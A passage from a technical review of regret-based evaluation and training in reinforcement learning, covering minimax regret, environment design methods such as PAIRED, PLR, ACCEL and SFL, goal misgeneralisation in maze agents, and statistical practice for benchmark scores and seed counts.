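| Shortest path, erratic | 5.36 ± 0.83 | 11.04 ± 0.96 | 4.99 ± 0.63 |
| Knapsack, ordinary | 2.30 ± 0.30 | 1.61 ± 0.07 | 1.61 ± 0.11 |
| Knapsack, erratic | 10.73 ± 1.50 | 20.54 ± 5.11 | 8.18 ± 0.84 |
| Portfolio, erratic | 0.43 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 |

With erratic costs, RESTRO reduced SPO+'s tail regret by 55% on shortest paths, 60% on knapsack problems and 7% on portfolios. It made no difference when costs were ordinary. Five seeds are enough to show the improvement on shortest paths with erratic costs, where the 95% interval for the reduction is about 4.8 to 7.3.

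Least squares comes closer to matching RESTRO, even though it ignores decisions. On erratic shortest-path problems, its tail regret was 0.37 higher than RESTRO's, with an interval from about −0.7 to 1.5, so the two may be equally good. Comparing the methods seed by seed on the same instances might narrow that interval. On erratic knapsack problems, the difference was 2.55 in RESTRO's favor, with an interval from about 0.7 to 4.4.

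Mandi and colleagues also scheduled ten tasks using predicted electricity prices. The better of two RESTRO variants had 1.3% lower tail regret than SPO+ on the original prices and 4.6% lower on an erratic version of them. They report these averages over five seeds without a standard deviation, so the improvements, especially the smaller one, could be due to chance.

The paper describes SPO+'s mean regret as low but gives figures only for the tail, so it is unclear how much mean regret RESTRO gives up, if any, to improve the tail. The tail figures put only loose limits on the means. Regret is never negative, so the mean must be at least a tenth of the CVaR over the worst 10%, and it can't exceed that CVaR. On erratic shortest paths, mean regret is therefore between 1.1 and 11.0 for SPO+ and between 0.5 and 5.0 for RESTRO, so either method could have the lower mean.

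## Maze-solving agents and worst-case performance

Some researchers who train maze-solving agents go further than RESTRO's reweighting and let an adversary, usually a second program, choose the training instances, which they call levels. They call the approach unsupervised environment design. After the agent trains on the chosen levels, the adversary picks new ones to suit the agent's current policy. The simplest alternative is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution.

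### Minimising return or maximising regret

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, and the adversary can choose among three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return picks a maze whose goal is walled off. Every policy scores zero there, so the agent gets no feedback about which actions are better. An adversary that maximises regret picks a hard but solvable maze instead, because regret is zero in the walled-off maze, where even the best policy scores zero.

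*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compared the two adversaries with domain randomisation by testing the trained agents on mazes designed by people. In one maze, Labyrinth, agents reached the goal in 40% of trials after training against a regret-maximising adversary, 10% after training against a return-minimising one, and 0% after domain randomisation. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from five seeds with ten trials each, so 18% is nine successes in 50 trials, and all nine could have come from a single seed.

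In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often a return-minimising adversary selects unsolvable mazes. In most of their settings, about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes from their main random generator. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even on ordinary mazes.

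### What minimax regret guarantees

Training an agent against a regret-maximising adversary aims to find Savage's minimax regret policy, the one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which this policy differs from the one that maximises the worst-case return. Policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. A has the better worst-case return, 0 against −1. But A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so B is the minimax regret policy.

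Maximising the average return can also lead to a policy that fails on some levels. In another of their examples, one policy scores 75 on every level and always succeeds, while five others average 80 but don't succeed everywhere. For instance, each of the five might score 0 on a different one of five levels and 100 on the other four. Changing how often each level appears doesn't help, because the five policies' scores average 80 on every level, so at least one of them always has an average return above 75. The steady policy's largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

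Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret avoids such failures under two conditions. First, every return must be clearly a success or a failure: the gap C between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns among successes and the spread among failures. Second, some policy must succeed on every solvable level. Any minimax-regret policy then does so too:

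1. On a solvable level, the always-successful policy loses at most the spread among successes. On an unsolvable level, it loses at most the spread among failures. Its regret is therefore below C everywhere.
2. The smallest achievable worst-case regret must then also be below C.
3. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it can't be a minimax-regret policy.

The adversary needs to know the regret on each maze, but regret is measured against the optimal policy, which nobody has for every maze. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent, called the antagonist, on the same mazes. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the first agent's average return, and rewards both the adversary and the antagonist for making this gap large. If training reaches an equilibrium in which neither the first agent nor the adversary and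 antagonist acting together can do better by changing strategy, the first agent has a minimax-regret policy. But training may never reach one, and the estimate is zero on any solvable maze that both agents fail.

### When the largest regret can't be reduced

Minimax regret limits only the largest regret, so a policy can satisfy it and still perform poorly on most levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the resulting training problem regret stagnation. In their example, some mazes are T-shaped, and the agent must turn left or right without seeing which side the goal is on. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. Guessing earns 0 on average, while a policy that knew the side would earn 1, so guessing has a regret of 1, and no policy can have lower regret on both versions of the maze. Ordinary mazes give a reward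 of at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9.

An agent that guesses in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze therefore has the lowest possible worst-case regret. The adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, so the agent rarely or never sees the mazes it could still learn to solve. Unavoidable regret did not change the ranking of route planners, but here it determines which mazes the agent trains on.

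A second experiment shows how loose the guarantee can become. An agent must pull the one correct lever out of 64, and its reward is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In the others it can't, and both rewards are ten times larger. Guessing in those levels earns an average of 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7, while the best possible reward is 10, so a regret of about 19.7 is unavoidable. The largest regret when the answer is visible is 2, so an agent could pull the wrong lever every time it sees the answer without raising its worst-case regret.

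A standard regret-based method guessed as well as possible when the correct lever was hidden, but it failed when the correct lever was visible because it had hardly trained on those levels. Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi, which trains the agent in stages. After the agent has trained on the levels with the largest regret, ReMiDi keeps the agent's behaviour on them roughly fixed and has a new adversary choose among levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. ReMiDi guessed as well as the standard method when the correct lever was hidden and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

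ReMiDi also did better than the standard method on four simulated walking robots, with ten seeds per method. The least certain result was for the Walker robot, where the average return was 344 for ReMiDi and 126 for the standard method. The 95% interval for that difference is about 168 to 268, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have a lot of unavoidable regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing methods estimate regret imperfectly.

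### Two stand-ins for regret

Later methods mostly drop the antagonist. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both usually estimate regret with either positive value loss (PVL) or maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), which use the agent's own predictions in place of an optimal policy.

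Write V(t) for the return that the agent predicts at step t, r(t) for the reward at that step, and γ for the discount factor. The prediction error is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t),

which is positive when a step goes better than the agent predicted. For an episode of T steps,

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) δ(k), 0 ), where k runs from t to the end of the episode,

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ [ R_max − V(t) ].

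The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors get. R_max is the highest return the agent has obtained on that level.

A maze reduced to a single decision shows how these work. Success earns 1, the agent succeeds with probability p, and it has succeeded at least once, so R_max is 1. If the agent predicts its own success rate correctly, then V = p and MaxMC is 1 − p, which is the true regret. PVL counts only pleasant surprises. A success beats the prediction by 1 − p and happens with probability p, so PVL averages p(1 − p). Wrong predictions, or a solvable maze that the agent has never solved, make both scores misleading:

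| Maze | Predicted return | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always solved | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both scores are zero on the maze with the largest regret. They are 0.4 on the maze the agent has mastered, because the agent underestimates its return there. An adversary using PVL would choose the mastered maze over the other two.

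*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) similarly criticises PVL because maximising it favours states where the agent does better than expected, which doesn't match the aim of finding large regret. MaxMC is closer to the definition of regret but needs enough attempts for R_max to approach the best possible return. Luck can also inflate R_max. If a level gives a return of 0 or 1 on a coin toss whatever the agent does, regret is zero, but MaxMC converges to 0.5. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that errors in these estimates can make the adversary concentrate on levels where the agent does badly because of randomness.

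### Scores that followed success

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked the two estimates on JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot with a laser range sensor has to reach a goal without hitting anything. They tested the best run of an agent trained by PLR with MaxMC on random levels and selected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared its scores with its success rates.

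MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. On a solvable level with a single reward for success, regret is one minus the success rate, so a good estimate of regret should have fallen. PVL was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn from a level, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the estimates track success rate rather than regret. They suspect the cause is inaccurate predictions by the agent, since a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't easily predict how well it will do. The 2,500 levels all test a single trained agent, so the size of these correlations could differ in another run.

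Much of the training went into mazes the agents could already solve. Averaged over training and three seeds, agents succeeded in 84% of attempts on the levels that PLR stored for training using MaxMC, and 97% on those that ACCEL stored.

Rutherford and colleagues instead score each level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. They interpret p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. In the single-decision maze, PVL would also average p(1 − p) if the agent's predictions were right. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures p directly by having the agent attempt a large batch of random levels. On JaxNav, SFL samples 5,000 levels, trains the agent on the 100 with the highest scores, and repeats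 the search after every 50 training updates.

Another agent was trained only on levels known to be solvable, with the failure rate, 1 − p, as the score. On these levels, the score is close to true regret. This agent did about as well as SFL, and no other method matched SFL on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set. Regret was therefore a good training signal on JaxNav when it was measured accurately. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score performed poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels, as a return-minimising adversary does.

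*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learnability is zero both on impossible levels and on solvable levels that the agent never solves. These solvable levels have the largest regret of all. A level that the agent solves once in 20 attempts on average can also have an estimated learnability of zero, since ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time.

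Some researchers still use the older estimates. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, use PVL to decide which parts of a sequence of increasingly difficult levels need more training. They interpret a high score as a sign of unexpectedly high returns and therefore learning potential, which describes PVL better than "regret" does. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for testing groups of agents, offers both PVL and MaxMC as regret scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses learnability because of Rutherford and colleagues' results, and *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters.

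### Testing an agent on its worst levels

Training on high-regret levels is supposed to make agents reliable in the worst case, but researchers usually tested them on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which measures the CVaR of success:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels and make sure that each is solvable.
2. Run the agent ten times on every level.
3. Select the worst α% of levels, for example the 1% with the lowest success rates.
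4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success in the new runs only.

The last step removes selection bias. Suppose an agent solves every level with probability 0.9 and attempts each of 10,000 levels ten times. By chance, it will fail some levels four or more times, and its average success rate on the 100 worst levels will be about 58%. In fresh runs it will solve those same levels 90% of the time, so reporting the first runs would understate its reliability.

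When every level is solvable, the best possible success rate on each level is 100%, so regret is 100% minus the success rate, and the levels with the lowest success rates also have the highest regret. If 18% of the levels were unsolvable, the worst 10% by success rate would all be unsolvable, and every agent would score zero on them.

On single-agent JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels for a wide range of α. On Minigrid, a simpler maze simulation, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL did clearly better on the worst random mazes. Extra tuning probably doesn't explain SFL's lead on JaxNav, since it had 60 tuning runs, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

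Rutherford and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds on these two tasks and five on two others, and reported the mean and standard error across seeds.

### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

Worst-case regret can also expose an agent that has learned to pursue the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, one that leads to the right behaviour in most of training but not elsewhere. Mazes with the cheese somewhere else are called distinguishing levels because the two goals usually lead to different behaviour there. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the proxy.

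If 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, a corner-running mouse loses at most 0.01 in average return. Its mean regret is also at most 0.01, so replacing mean value with mean regret changes nothing. But its worst-case regret is close to 1 because it gets nothing in some mazes where the cheese is within reach.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about this, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. First, if training finds a policy within ε of the best average return, and the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere. Second, if training finds a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same set. The second holds because the mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze and the smallest worst-case regret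 is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels.

The second theorem needs a correction when the agent can't see everything, because unavoidable regret on some levels weakens the guarantee on the rest. In the lever game, the guarantee would allow a regret of 19.7 on levels where an agent can lose at most 2. Both theorems describe what the two objectives permit, but a real training method may not come close to either optimum.

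The experiments compared domain randomisation with PLR and ACCEL, using eight seeds for the cheese mazes. Each regret-based method used one of two estimates of regret. The first subtracts the agent's current average return on a maze from the highest return it has had there, much like MaxMC. The second replaces the highest observed return with the optimal return, which a shortest-path algorithm can compute.

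With 1% distinguishing levels, domain randomisation produced mice that ran to the corner, while both regret-based methods produced mice that found the cheese, whichever estimate they used. Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to do the same. At 1%, its mice could still navigate, since they did well when the cheese was in the corner and reached the corner even when it wasn't. The regret-based methods succeeded because they trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels came up at random.

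The scores in this test are average returns, and about 7% of the test mazes are unsolvable, so even a perfect mouse would average no more than about 0.93. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore compare the results with those of mice trained only on distinguishing levels. This comparison would not have been necessary with mean regret, because a perfect mouse would score zero.

Each regret-based method also failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. PLR could store only levels that it happened to generate, and the main version of ACCEL could copy a maze with cheese outside the corner but couldn't move the cheese. When its edits could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL trained mice to find it even when the original mazes always had it in the corner.

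In a third environment, Keys and Chests, the estimate itself failed. The mouse earns rewards by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time gathering them. Because chests are scarce on these levels, the mouse rarely gets a high return by luck, and the highest recorded return stays well below the true optimum.

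For example, suppose the best possible return on a distinguishing level is 2.9, and the mouse averages 1.5 with a record of 1.8. Its true regret is 1.4, but the estimate, which is the record minus the average, is 0.3. An ordinary level with a record of 2.9 and an average of 2.4 has an estimated regret of 0.5, so the adversary ranks it higher. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program find the true optimum by checking 21,600 orders for collecting keys and chests on each level. With that optimum, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

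## Video games and robot control without a known optimum

A program could find the best play in Keys and Chests by checking every possible order, but most video games and robot simulations are far too large for this. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that exact dynamic programming, which works out the best action in every state, is practical only for small problems. The state of one widely used simulated humanoid consists of 376 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, the humanoid would have about 10^113 possible states.

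When the optimum is unknown, researchers can't compute regret, so they report the return. This works for a single task, but returns from games with different scoring are hard to combine.

### Scores relative to a human player

Researchers who test agents on Atari games usually put the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score).

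A player who presses buttons at random has a normalised score of 0, and an average human has a normalised score of 1. If the random player gets 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 700, the agent's normalised score is 0.5.

This rescaling doesn't change how agents rank within a game, but it does change how much each game counts in an average across games. When the human barely beats the random player, the denominator is small, so a modest gain in points produces a huge normalised score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In a set of 55 games, one such score adds more than 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as playing every game at human level.

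Many papers report the median score across games instead. The median is robust to such outliers, but an agent could score zero on almost half the games without changing it.

### The optimality gap

Agarwal and colleagues recommend another measure, which they call the optimality gap. It needs a target score γ, usually 1, and averages the shortfall below it over all games and runs:

optimality gap = average of max(γ − x, 0), where x is the normalised score of one run on one game.

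Despite its name, this isn't regret. The target is a chosen standard, not the optimum, and an agent gets no credit for exceeding it. Suppose the highest possible normalised scores on two games were known to be 2 and 10:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first game (optimum 2) | 0.6 | 1 | B |
| Score on the second game (optimum 10) | 9 | 1 | A |
| Mean score | 4.8 | 1 | A |
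| Mean regret | 1.2 | 5 | A |
| Optimality gap (target 1) | 0.2 | 0 | B |

Agent B has an optimality gap of zero and a mean regret of 5. The optimality gap is γ minus the mean of the capped scores, and the difference comes entirely from the cap. Without the cap, the measure would rank agents exactly as the mean score does.

The cap applies to each run separately, so inconsistent training also raises the gap. An agent that scores 0.5 in one run and 1.5 in another averages 1, but its optimality gap is 0.25.

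The cap makes no difference on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, because researchers divide each return by the maximum of 1,000. No score exceeds 1, so the optimality gap is one minus the mean. The cap does matter on Atari. When Agarwal and colleagues compared algorithms trained for 200 million frames, the optimality gap ranked them differently from the median. Newer algorithms had generally improved on average relative to humans, but they seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level. This is useful to someone who wants an agent that is competent at every game, but the cap is a poor fit for someone who wants the highest total score, because it ignores any gains above human level.

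### Stand-ins for the optimum

Other researchers keep the formula for regret but replace the unknown optimum with something they can measure. In *DyBBT*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this for a system that books restaurants and taxis through conversation. They compared the system during training with its fully trained version, which they assumed to be close to optimal. They plotted cumulative regret and took its slowing growth as support for their theory.

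That evidence is weak, because a system that settles during training will approach its final version however good or bad that version is. Suppose a system learns to complete 60% of bookings and then stops improving, while the best possible system would complete 90%. Its regret per conversation relative to its final version falls to zero, so the cumulative curve goes flat. But it still completes an average of 0.3 fewer bookings per conversation than the best possible system, so its cumulative regret relative to that system keeps rising in a straight line.

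Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, uses the agent's own best past experience as the comparator. In a deterministic game, that can be the single best episode so far, since repeating the same actions gives the same score. Where chance plays a part, Berseth averages the best 5% of episodes, taken either from the whole of training or from recent data. The measure for one task is

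(best experience − learned policy) / (best experience − untrained policy),

and Berseth averages it over tasks. An agent that starts at 0, ends up averaging 40 and has a best 5% averaging 100 gets 0.6.

The purpose is to distinguish agents that score low because they never found good behaviour from those that found it but failed to learn it. In experiments with two common algorithms, PPO and DQN, the agent's best experience was often two to three times as good as its learned policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to explore, the learned policy scored close to zero even though the agent had produced many episodes with much higher scores.

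Luck can inflate this comparator, as it inflated the record scores in the maze experiments. If a policy's returns are bell-shaped with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, its best 5% of episodes average about 141. Even an optimal policy would appear to fall short by 41. Berseth acknowledges that the measure may overestimate the gap and checks it on deterministic games, where a gap remained. Part of that gap came from the random actions DQN takes to explore. Without them, the policy came close to the best 5% on a simplified version of Breakout.

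Each agent has its own comparator, which is a bigger problem for rankings. Mean regret and mean value rank policies the same way only when every policy has the same comparator. Berseth found that giving agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised their returns but also widened the gap, because their best episodes improved more than their policies did. Agents with the bonus therefore rank higher by return and lower by the gap. An agent that finds one mediocre routine and repeats it perfectly would have no gap. The gap is good for diagnosing what limits an agent, but it shouldn't be used to choose between agents.

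A third stand-in is the best score among the methods under comparison. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use it in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe robot control, to scale a measure of how quickly agents learn, and warn that the result is only relative to the methods compared. When such ratios are averaged, adding a policy can reverse the ranking of two others, the same defect that Chernoff found in worst-case regret. Suppose policy A scores 10 and 5 on two tasks, and policy B scores 6 and 10. The best score on each task is 10, so A averages 0.75 of the best and B averages 0.8. A third policy that scores 5 and 20 raises the best score on the second task to 20. A's average then falls to 0.625 and B's to 0.55, so A now ranks above B.

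When the optimal value is unknown, researchers sometimes use an upper bound in its place: the largest possible reward per step divided by one minus the discount factor. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 100. But a robot that needs 50 steps to stand up before it can earn any reward could reach at most about 61, so a perfect controller would appear to have a regret of about 39.

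### What 100 runs showed on Atari 100k

The policy's own score has to be reliable, whatever the comparator. Agarwal and colleagues tested the reliability of such scores in 2021 on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs per game, and a few from 10 or 20.

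Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game, or 13,000 training runs in all. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a researcher with only a few runs might have reported. The score of a run was the average return over 100 episodes after training, which hides how much one trained policy varies between episodes. Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return*, give the example of a robot cook that makes superb breakfasts on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest.

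Published medians for these older algorithms, based on five runs each, had put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. The median was also biased. For SPR, the expected median from five runs was about 0.03 higher than from 100 runs, a difference of more than a third of SPR's average lead over a version of DrQ.

To find out how many runs a comparison needs, they compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. When they compared medians, they needed about 25 runs per game to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% improvement. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still have medians 20% apart.

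CURL's published lead over DER had a different cause. CURL's result came from 20 runs, more than any of the others, but its evaluation procedure used maximum scores instead of scores at the end of training. Taking the maximum biases the result upward. If ten evaluations of the same policy vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will average about 15 points above the true value. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's procedure to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published result, and under equal conditions they found strong evidence that DER was better. Extra runs would not have corrected the bias, since every run had it.

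They found similar problems on two other benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were claimed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, UCB-DrAC had been presented as an improvement on PLR, the level-selection method used for mazes, but its estimated chance of beating PLR on a randomly chosen game was only 40% to 50%.

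### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM). To compute it for ten runs on each of 26 games:

1. Pool all 260 normalised scores and sort them.
2. Discard the lowest 65 and the highest 65.
3. Average the remaining 130.

Like the median, the interquartile mean (IQM) ignores extreme scores, but it averages the middle half of the data instead of using only the one or two middle games. On Atari 100k, its confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's, and it detected a given improvement with far fewer runs.

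Because the IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, however, an algorithm that fails completely in a tenth of its runs can have almost the same IQM as one that never fails. The IQM is therefore a poor choice when rare failures matter, as they did with bandits.

The IQM can also break the agreement between value and regret. If the comparator is the same number for every game, such as a human score of 1, the IQM of the shortfalls is one minus the IQM of the scores, and the rankings match. If each game has its own optimum, they may not:

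| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values on four games (optima 2, 4, 6 and 20) | 2, 2, 6, 8 | 0, 4, 5, 18 | |
| Regrets | 0, 2, 0, 12 | 2, 0, 1, 2 | |
| Mean value | 4.5 | 6.75 | B |
| Mean regret | 3.5 | 1.25 | B |
| IQM of value | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| IQM of regret | 1 | 1.5 | A |

The games at the extremes differ when sorted by value or by regret, so step 2 discards different results. Policy A's IQM of regret excludes its regret of 12 on the last game. With four scores the IQM equals the median, so medians can disagree in the same way.

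### The stratified bootstrap

The IQM has no simple formula for its standard error, so Agarwal and colleagues estimate its uncertainty with the bootstrap, which reuses the observed runs to imitate repeating the experiment. With ten runs per game, the procedure is:

1. For each game separately, draw ten scores at random from that game's ten runs, putting each score back after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
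2. Compute the IQM of the 260 scores drawn.
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times.
4. Sort the resulting IQMs. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

"Stratified" means that runs are drawn separately for each game, so every imitation experiment has ten runs of every game. The interval therefore describes how the result might change with new training runs on the same 26 games, but not how it might change with other games.

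Agarwal and colleagues checked the method on 200 runs of DER. The intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For a plain mean over many games, much of this is because scores resampled from N runs vary less than scores from fresh runs, by a factor of √((N − 1)/N). With three runs, this makes the interval about 18% too narrow, so it contains the true value about 89% of the time instead of 95%. With ten runs, the interval is 5% too narrow and contains the true value about 94% of the time.

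The error is worse on a single task, because mistakes in estimating the spread of scores can't average out across games. With five runs and bell-shaped scores, a bootstrap interval is typically more than a third narrower than the standard small-sample interval.

### How many seeds are enough

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example of a false positive. Two sets of runs used the same algorithm and settings on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with five seeds per set. The bootstrap interval for the difference between the sets ran from 259 to 1,564 points, and a standard significance test also favoured the first set.

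A test at the 5% level should find a difference between two identical algorithms one time in 20. To measure the actual rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly split random selections of them into two groups. With five seeds per group, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows for small samples and unequal spreads, found one slightly more than 5% of the time. They recommend Welch's test and advise against using the bootstrap on a single task with fewer than 20 seeds.

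Tests on small samples can also miss real differences. Two versions of an algorithm called DDPG averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points over five seeds, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Colas and colleagues calculate that if the true difference were the observed 1,382 points, a one-sided test, which checks for an advantage in only one direction, would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds per version and 19% of the time with ten. A two-sided test would miss it about two-thirds of the time with five seeds and about 30% of the time with ten.

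Such calculations depend on a standard deviation that usually comes from a small pilot study. In another of their examples, a researcher needs 17 seeds per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. If a five-seed pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, the calculation will give seven.

Faster simulators make it practical to run more training seeds. CRAX runs on graphics processors and can reportedly complete 500 million steps of training in as little as 13 minutes. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measured how the 95% interval narrowed as they added seeds. Averaged over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and safety cost, its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Averaging over more runs would alone reduce the half-width from 90% to only 57% at five seeds. The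 rest of the drop is probably because more runs also give a better estimate of the spread, so the interval needs less extra margin.

Further seeds narrowed the interval more slowly. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% of the mean on the two easiest tasks but still about 30% on three others. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results, which is enough to separate similar algorithms on the easy tasks but not on the hard ones.

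On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree closely and the next 17 varied more. With bell-shaped scores and a standard small-sample interval, this would happen to a given algorithm less than 4% of the time. Here it happened in averages over eight algorithms, on two of the eight tasks, which suggests that scores on those tasks are not bell-shaped, perhaps because a few runs scored far from the rest.

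Recent practice still varies. Berseth used four seeds. Zhang and colleagues used five, which they fixed in advance to match an earlier study. Fixing the seeds makes a result easier to reproduce, but as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the result would hold with other seeds, and a particular set may suit one algorithm better than another.

### The case against large benchmarks

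In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) give the most demanding estimate, concluding that researchers shouldn't rely on the bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small, classic environments, about 334,000 times for each pair, and treated the resulting scores as the true scores. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sample sizes and counted how often the intervals missed the true scores.

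This does not contradict the finding that ten runs per game are enough, because the two studies set different standards. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether one algorithm's interval contained its true median or IQM. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. They also used the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme runs, because the IQM hides an algorithm's failures. The number of runs needed also depends on the weight given to each environment. One scheme chooses the weights so that no algorithm can come first through a favourable weighting alone. Under that scheme, the intervals were reliable with about ten seeds, but only because they were too wide to separate the algorithms.

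A reliable interval can still be too wide to be useful. With 100 seeds and equal weights, the average width was 0.15 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless one algorithm was clearly ahead everywhere. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because Jordan and colleagues count two algorithms as tied whenever their intervals overlap. For two independent algorithms with equally wide intervals, an interval for the difference between them would need only about half as many seeds.

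Even so, this takes a lot of computation. Testing eight algorithms on 14 environments with 1,000 seeds requires 112,000 training runs, which is feasible if each lasts a few minutes. For Atari, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take about 55 years of processor time for a single algorithm.

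Jordan and colleagues also object that a benchmark shows which algorithm did best without explaining why. Of the 144 experimental reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from the NeurIPS 2022 conference, 131 compared performance and only 51 included an experiment on how an algorithm works. They argue for more such experiments, usually on problems small enough to study thoroughly.

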